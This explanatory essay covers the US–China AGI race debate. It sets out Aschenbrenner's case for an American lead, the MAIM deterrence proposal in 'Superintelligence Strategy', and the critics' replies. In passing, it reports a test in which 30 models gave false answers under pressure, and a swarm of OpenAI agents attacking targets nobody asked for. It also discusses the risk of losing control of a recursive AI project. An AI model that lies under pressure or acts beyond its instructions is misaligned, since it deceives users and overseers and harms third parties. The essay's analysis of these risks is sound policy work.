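# The US–China AGI race: "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" and the skeptics

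## What is the argument over a US–China AGI race about?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. Since 2023, American researchers, executives and investors have disagreed over whether the United States is in a race with China to build it, and what the US government should do if it is. Some want the US to win and keep a long lead. Others expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to win outright, or think China is further behind than talk of a race implies. Safety affects the whole dispute because nobody yet has a dependable way to make very capable AI do what its makers intend, and faster development leaves less time to find one.

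### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a US Senate committee that AGI is "a weakly defined term" (Altman 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He defined it as a system that handles harder and harder problems at human level across many fields. "Many fields" is a lower bar than "roughly all intellectual work", so people who give different dates for AGI may be expecting much the same events. Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

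An intelligence explosion might carry the world quickly from AGI to superintelligence. In this scenario, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research, and progress becomes very fast. This possibility is why a race over AI could differ from a race over, say, electric cars. Suppose one country is six months ahead. At the ordinary pace of research, its lead amounts to six months of progress. If AI systems then made research ten times faster, the same six months would contain five years of progress at the old rate. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and people dispute how much faster research would go and whether something else would slow it down.

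Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some companies let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Other companies guard their weights because a thief could copy in an afternoon a model that took months to train.

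Export controls rely on the fact that chips are physical goods, which a government can stop at a border. The term here means the US rules, in force since October 2022, that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

### How a race could affect safety

If a model does badly on a safety test, even a simple one, its developer has to start repairs with no guarantee of when they will end. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published in March 2025, describes one such test by researchers at the center and the company Scale AI. They asked each model a neutral factual question to find out what it answered without pressure, then pressured it to give a false answer and compared the two. None of the 30 models stayed honest in more than half of the cases. Telling the models to be honest helped slightly and changing their internal workings helped moderately, but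 neither solved the problem.

While a developer tests and repairs a new model, a rival can catch up. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on this work and still come out first. With only a two-month lead, the same work would let the rival overtake it. Developers seldom know exactly how far along a rival is, and one that overestimates a rival's progress will hurry unnecessarily. The rival, seeing this, hurries as well. Both might prefer that they both test properly, but neither can easily check that the other is doing so.

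The worse a racer thinks losing would be, the more risk it will accept. Suppose that skipping the tests adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while running them adds twenty points to the chance of losing the race. Skipping then looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks losing is more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. A government convinced that losing means living under a rival's orders may therefore skip tests that a company afraid only of losing customers would usually run. This calculation also leaves out the harm an accident would do beyond the racer's own borders. As the Center for AI Safety wrote in its summary of "Superintelligence Strategy", a state that lost control of a superintelligence could endanger every state, including those that took no part in the decision.

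The opposite claim is that the way to make AI safe is to get far ahead and then use part of the lead to be careful. A developer with a two-month lead may have to choose between testing and winning, but one with a two-year lead can stop for months to fix a problem and still be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American victory relies on this claim.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends on several conditions holding at once. The leader has to use the extra time, not just keep its lead. It has to keep its model weights secret, because a single theft would erase the lead. Its effort to pull ahead must not frighten the other side into moving faster. It also has to be ahead of every competitor, including those in its own country. An American company a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, in which case it has no spare time unless the government or an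 agreement among the companies provides it.

That last condition is relevant now. In September 2026 the heads of two leading American developers, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, both called for the work to slow down amid fears that safety measures were lagging, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Their companies compete with each other regardless of China. But analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, published a few days later, blamed the contest between the two countries, which they thought could drive humanity "off a cliff". Both kinds of competition probably add to the pressure, though it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A policy aimed at China alone would leave the competition between companies in place.

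### How China entered the debate

Washington began restricting China's access to AI chips before most politicians had given AGI any thought. The Commerce Department issued its rules on 7 October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT came out. Sellers now needed a licence to send certain advanced chips, or parts for supercomputers, to China. Because Chinese firms could otherwise have made the chips themselves, the rules also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping certain advanced Chinese plants without a licence. These limits applied to plants making logic chips, which carry out calculations, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, with separate thresholds for memory chips. Officials would generally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned plants covered by the limits, and would judge foreign-owned plants in China case by case.

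Officials gave military and moral reasons for the export controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they said China used advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, said China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030" and tied that aim to surveillance and the modernisation of China's armed forces. The announcement did not mention AGI or superintelligence. The idea that the controls protect an American lead in a race to AGI came later, and people may support them today for the original reasons or for this one.

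The other half of the argument came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Altman asked for regulation. He said government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that a new American agency could govern American companies but could do nothing about whatever might "bombard us from outside the United States", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

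There are two ways to respond to Durbin. One is to extend the rules abroad, which was Altman's choice. He said the US should "lead here and do things first" and then help to set up something global, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. He thought this was workable because few companies make competitive AI chips and the US has power over them. The 2022 controls rely on the same fact, but they use it to hold China back rather than to bring every country under shared rules. The other response is to go easy on companies at home, in case rules that bind only Americans let another country, nearly always assumed to be China, reach AGI first. Within weeks, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued against this reasoning in *Foreign Affairs*.

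Two years later, the race had become the official theme. Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where Senator Ted Cruz asked him how close China was. Altman replied that it was hard to say how far ahead the US was, but that it was "not a huge amount of time". Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". By September 2026 he was calling for development to slow down. AI's capabilities had changed a great deal over those three years, so it is reasonable that his views changed too. But his company also stood to gain or lose from each of these positions, so his testimony is better evidence of how the argument changed than of how close China was.

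### The authors and their interests

Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI before he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay, in June 2024. The next month he launched a hedge fund of the same name to invest in AI. It made enormous gains, then lost most of its assets in July 2026 when chip stocks fell and its lenders called for cash. Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives a lower starting figure of more than $20 billion. He had to sell most of his publicly traded holdings at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. In November 2026 he still managed more than $10 billion and was talking to banks and investors about a relaunch. An estimated $5 billion of this was a stake in Anthropic, so close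 to half the fund may depend on a single American AI developer.

A national drive to build AI as fast as possible would probably be good for such a portfolio. But he wrote the essay before the fund existed, and if he believed his forecast, he would be expected to invest accordingly. His holdings are a reason to check his arguments carefully. The crash is little evidence for or against them, since he had borrowed heavily, and a forecast for the decade can be right even if a fund based on it runs out of cash in a bad month.

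Dan Hendrycks wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with two co-authors. When it appeared in March 2025, he directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns on the dangers of AI. In November 2026 he went further than the paper and called for a pause in training the most advanced models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

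Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in AI, so he had taken a side on competition with China well before *Superintelligence Strategy* was published. His main post now is at the rocket maker Relativity Space, which lists him as executive chairman and chief executive. He has reportedly put nearly $800 million into the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *A Rocket Maker Burned Through Cash, Then Eric Schmidt Swooped In* (2025).

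The third author, Alexandr Wang, has the most direct stake. In March 2025 he was chief executive of Scale AI, whose researchers had worked with Hendrycks's center on the honesty test. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg hired him to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he is now Meta's chief AI officer. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, gave Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 as $130 billion to $145 billion, nearly double the year before. Wang's running of the lab does not strictly contradict the warning he helped write about bids for superintelligence, because that warning concerned states that try to dominate other states, and Meta is a company. But a foreign government watching the lab grow might not care much about that distinction.

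The skeptics have ties to the industry too. Toner studied Chinese AI while living in Beijing, then joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She was its director of strategy when she joined OpenAI's board (OpenAI, 2021). She was still on the board in mid-2023, when she argued against a common excuse for leaving AI companies unregulated. She was also on the board when it dismissed Altman that November (he soon returned), and she has since left it. CSET now lists her as executive director.

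Xiao is a former OpenAI researcher who moved into venture capital and cofounded Leonis Capital. She was still at the firm when Fortune published *OpenAI Researcher turned VC on what we’re missing on the AI Bubble* (2026). The firm invests in AI startups, and the backers of its $25 million fund include researchers and executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). Such an investor would normally welcome light regulation, so her part in the 2023 article went, if anything, against her interest.

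Ding has no such investments on record. He is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University and a senior fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and he studies how past technological revolutions changed the balance between great powers. He is linked to the other camp by a 2023 fellowship from a program of Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jeffrey Ding*. Three of these seven people, Aschenbrenner, Toner and Xiao, have held positions at OpenAI.

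### Where they part

Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or dictate to its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. If it would, coming second could be a disaster, and every month matters. If it would only make a country richer and better armed, a great power can live with second place, as great powers have before.

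Analysts usually measure how close China is by how many months its best model trails the best American one. This measure assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since it describes Chinese developers, short of some resources and steered by Beijing's priorities, as also competing on other kinds of progress.

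The third question is whether trying to win makes the outcome safer. People who agree on the first two questions can still disagree on this one. Of two people who believe that superintelligence would be decisive and that China is close behind, one may conclude that the US must move faster, and the other may conclude that moving faster is the most likely way to cause an accident or a war.

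## Why does Aschenbrenner say the United States must win?

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argues that whichever country leads on superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that only a long American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. He expected AGI by about 2027, and thought AI systems would soon afterwards take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same result from less compute) into a year or less. His case for winning also depends on who else might get the resulting systems.

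### From faster research to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons could get through a century of military invention in under ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a large technological lead means in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

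Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is a poor guide to a war with China. Aschenbrenner argues separately that nuclear deterrents would fail too. He says better sensors could find missile submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

This is the hardest step to believe. An attacker would have to find nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Factories take time to build, so the interceptors would help a country with a lead of years more than one with a lead of months. For a lead of months, Aschenbrenner relies instead on hacking that disables a rival's forces, drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical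 obstacles would slow this down.

Aschenbrenner also fears that a Chinese victory would make dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or rebel. Robot forces built to obey one leader would remove that danger. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, makes trusting it too risky.

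### How China could compete

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be at best comparable to those of second-tier American developers. He still thought China could compete if it built more than the US and stole the algorithms.

China could apparently already make chips at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia had used for its A100 AI chip. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's equivalent gave a half to a third of the performance for the money, and he thought China could bear the extra cost. On his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore about a tenth of the data centre's cost, and tripling it would add only about a fifth to the total. He conceded, however, that how many such chips China could make was an open question.

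Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire US had.

Aschenbrenner saw algorithms as America's main advantage, possibly worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal them. Some people replied that stolen methods are useless without hands-on experience. He answered that Chinese engineers already had it, and that someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's call. Stealing model weights would be worse, because a copy of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion. His most urgent advice was therefore to lock down the labs, which makes sense even if the rest of his argument is wrong.

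### Why he wants a lead and not a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would be strongly tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of cheating.

He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The US and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had cut to zero, the first to rebuild could have threatened everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would be like an agreement to cut to zero, because a short secret effort, or "breakout", could bring a decisive advantage.

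He therefore wants the democracies to be about two years ahead and to spend part of that lead on safety. They might, for example, pause for six months during an intelligence explosion while researchers check that they can control the systems. Once an American victory was clear, the US would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. But China would have little reason to trust a promise of non-interference that the US could break without consequence, and Chinese leaders could work this out long before the offer came.

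An illustrative calculation shows why Aschenbrenner wants a lead of two years rather than two months. He puts ordinary algorithmic progress at 0.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, so each year a developer needs about a third as much compute for the same result. At that pace, a two-month lead makes the leader's algorithms 10^(0.5 × 2/12), or about 1.2, times as efficient as the rival's. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would make them 10^(5 × 2/12), or about 7, times as efficient.

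The explosion makes a lead worth more but doesn't lengthen it. If China goes through the same explosion two months after the US, the US is still only two months ahead. If the US then delayed six months for safety, China would be four months ahead, which at the faster pace is a factor of about 46. With a two-year lead, the same delay would leave the US 18 months ahead.

### The Project

A national lead does little for safety if several American companies are competing with each other. Aschenbrenner's solution is the government-led effort he predicts in *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of "Situational Awareness", and which he expected to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would more or less voluntarily merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to nationalise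 the companies, which might work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge for several reasons. Private companies probably could not keep out Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. No chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Regulators would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when somebody might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run.

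But he presents The Project mainly as a prediction. Governments ignore a threat, he says, and then react all at once, as the US did to Covid in early 2020. The US government was slow to act on the atomic bomb too. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar recommendation, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The commission used Aschenbrenner's analogy, though that doesn't prove it got the idea from him. Aschenbrenner also wanted his project to create an authority that could order a delay, a purpose the quoted recommendation doesn't mention.

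### Objections to racing for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, but conclude that racing for it would be extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the American effort before it succeeded. It might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the American lead would be too short to leave time for safety work. The system would also be hard to control, because only a very sudden jump in ability would give one country a decisive advantage, and such a jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control.

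They add that whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower the government at home. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American power for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements failed the first time they were tested. But his own account of dictatorship weakens this reply, because the always-obedient robot soldiers it describes would not refuse illegal orders in America either.

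Katzke and Futerman think states could agree not to race, because each would prefer that neither raced. They give an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back too.

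The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. Aschenbrenner's view is close to this, since he thinks a sole winner could use its position to make the world safe. Katzke and Futerman put the payoff low because of the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny. Their view is more persuasive as long as nobody can reliably control a superintelligent system, but a government that trusts its engineers to do so may disagree.

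Inspection is a further problem. Katzke and Futerman say a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, but they acknowledge that better algorithms could reduce the size needed. The decade of progress in a year that Aschenbrenner describes would mean a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, so inspectors who looked for large data centres would have to stop an intelligence explosion before it started. After that, his worry about breakout looks justified.

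Another objection is that "Situational Awareness" might help start the race. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this risk in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read the essay. But even if Chinese leaders never read it, they could still respond to American officials who act on its ideas. China also does not pursue every powerful technology as fast as it can. For example, it imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he created the first gene-edited babies.

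The best reply is that China had other reasons for alarm. It already wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the American chip controls came almost two years before the essay. The essay itself therefore matters less, but the objection still applies to policy. A country can try to lead in AI by using it in factories and services without racing to superintelligence, and American talk of decisive advantage could lead it to start racing.

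Superintelligence may also be less decisive than both sides of this argument assume. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. Armed drones still need minerals, components and supply lines. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out ways either country might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would solve robotics and then build the factories, which might make the leader's economy grow by tens of percent a year. If so, China's industrial advantage would be temporary. But that growth would have to come before China had its own superintelligence.

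### His forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the direction of AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

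This is still far from a decade of progress in a year. If the 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The calculation is crude, since AI also helps people with the remaining work and makes new kinds of research possible. But it shows that automating a large share of the work can bring a much smaller increase in speed.

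Spending has also gone roughly as he expected. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028, models would be trained on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Meta alone expects its capital spending to exceed that figure in 2026. That money pays for many sites and other equipment, so it doesn't show that anyone has a single cluster on the scale he described.

The Project had not begun by early December 2026, although his timeline allows another two years. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. Later it issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged companies to accept closer outside scrutiny. So far, the government has acted more like a regulator than the head of a Manhattan Project. But it did adopt the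 idea of a race. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* compares the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan to the effort to build the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner called export controls a "huge deal" and wanted the US to protect its lead, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. In September 2026, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) still listed whether to restrict China's access to the best chips as an open decision. A government that believed every month of lead might decide the country's survival would probably not have allowed the H200 sales. Either the US government hasn't "woken up" in Aschenbrenner's sense, or it has considered his argument and disagrees.

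Diplomacy has gone a little better than Aschenbrenner expected. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit what either side can build, so it hardly tests his claim that a treaty would be unstable.

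### Amodei's version of the argument

Amodei would also use the American lead to make time for safety work, but he would start now. He wrote his September essay after a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

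He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" directed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).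 The controls may gain time, but they also make China less willing to slow down.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei would seek an agreement with China before the US had clearly won. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would require testing and outside evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

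Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he complains that Anthropic, which tries to set a good example from the front of the race, also pushes its rivals to go faster by staying there.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, the US lead is at most half of what Aschenbrenner wanted, and his six-month safety delay would use up at least half of it.

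The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay in its December 2026 post "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors did not have to stop. A six-week delay by every leading American company would probably achieve more, but it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

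## Would rivals sabotage a bid for superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely on an American lead, which is no use if China can wreck the leading American project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China could do so and would. They think a rival's superintelligence threatens other states because the rival will either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate to everyone else. They therefore expect a state that sees such a project coming to disable it before it succeeds, and a state that anticipates this has little reason to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD).

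The most feared project in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. Its example is an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. A rival might tolerate powerful foreign AI as long as its own stayed close behind, but a recursion could open a large gap quickly.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and notes that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the US held back both times, and the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb. The paper also mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

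### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a hands-off approach, in which governments put no limits on AI developers, chip sales or the release of model weights. Supporters of this approach say AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, because a cure takes longer to develop than an engineered pathogen takes to spread, and because power and water systems can run on unpatched software for years.

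*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would all stop once their models showed some dangerous ability. It argues that armed forces want exactly those abilities and that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks's call in November 2026 for a pause in training doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the paper objects to a moratorium that nobody can enforce. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a government has less to fear from holding back if it thinks a "safe loss" is likely, meaning that the rival wins but the loser remains safe.

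"Superintelligence Strategy" argues mainly against a bid for monopoly, such as the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. It argues that satellites would easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips, and that China would not wait for the US to finish. After mapping the possible outcomes of such a project, the paper concludes that the typical one is extreme escalation. This could happen even if the project gave the US no decisive advantage, because China would treat the attempt itself as hostile.

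### The escalation ladder

A state that wants to stop a project need not begin with missiles. The paper's example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

- espionage
- covert sabotage
- overt cyberattacks
- physical attacks on data centres or their power plants
- wider hostilities, which may threaten things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building the data centre underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished.

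Without rules, this standoff could easily lead to war. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that each side make clear what it would do at each stage of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war. Governments would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspectors would check that a site was running ordinary AI services and not a recursion. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether the site complied, which would protect trade secrets. If relations improved, states could undertake a slow recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits.

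The rest of "Superintelligence Strategy" covers nonproliferation and competitiveness. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, it recommends that states track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and agree not to release the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology. To keep the US competitive, it recommends that the country secure its supply of drones and make AI chips at home, since a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's chip supply.

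### Where they differ from Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner wants American labs to be secure against Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower "implausible". They say it could take years and that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They argue that removing these researchers would drive talent abroad, and that moving everyone else to an isolated site would alarm China. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to leak the weights.

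For Aschenbrenner, a Chinese theft of model weights would destroy the lead that gives the US time for safety work. By MAIM's logic, the theft would instead weaken China's reason to attack, because it would narrow the gap between the two countries.

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and Hendrycks and colleagues' "Superintelligence Strategy" both recognize that states might attack their rivals' computing clusters. Aschenbrenner raises this danger in a footnote and still concludes that the US should try to win, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy around it.

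### The safety argument

MAIM could make AI safer by removing the incentive to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of a full-speed recursion, even with the best safeguards now available. A government that feared defeat might start one anyway, accepting a risk of 10% or more. "Superintelligence Strategy" contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million.

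If the threat of sabotage kept every state from starting an intelligence recursion, researchers would have more time to learn how to control one. But the threat might instead drive projects into hiding, where no one would inspect them and developers would have even more reason to rush.

### Could states tell when to act?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that states could draw a workable red line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that waiting until research is fully automated would be too late, because a decisive advantage might follow soon afterwards. Crossing any earlier line would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. A state could also advance in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

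Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion is a usable red line because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

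But the automation of research is gradual, so it is less obvious than a national blackout. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, and it is hard to say at what share China should have acted.

A rival also has to detect a bid for superintelligence before it can sabotage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies might miss a breakthrough like that. They might also see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and set off a needless attack. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who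 monitors a rival's progress can steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could misread each other in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's inspections would reduce these errors. This is only a partial answer because, as Abecassis notes, the argument is circular. States need good information to make the threat work, but MAIM relies on the threat to get them that information. Until inspections begin, a policy of attacking on suspicion makes every false alarm more dangerous.

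### How much is MAIM like MAD?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. A nuclear attack is a clear red line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate, and the retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the clear red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

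Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on prevention rather than retaliation. A state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, and the saboteur does not have to survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The reply answers several points on the list, but it also removes much of what made the comparison with MAD reassuring.

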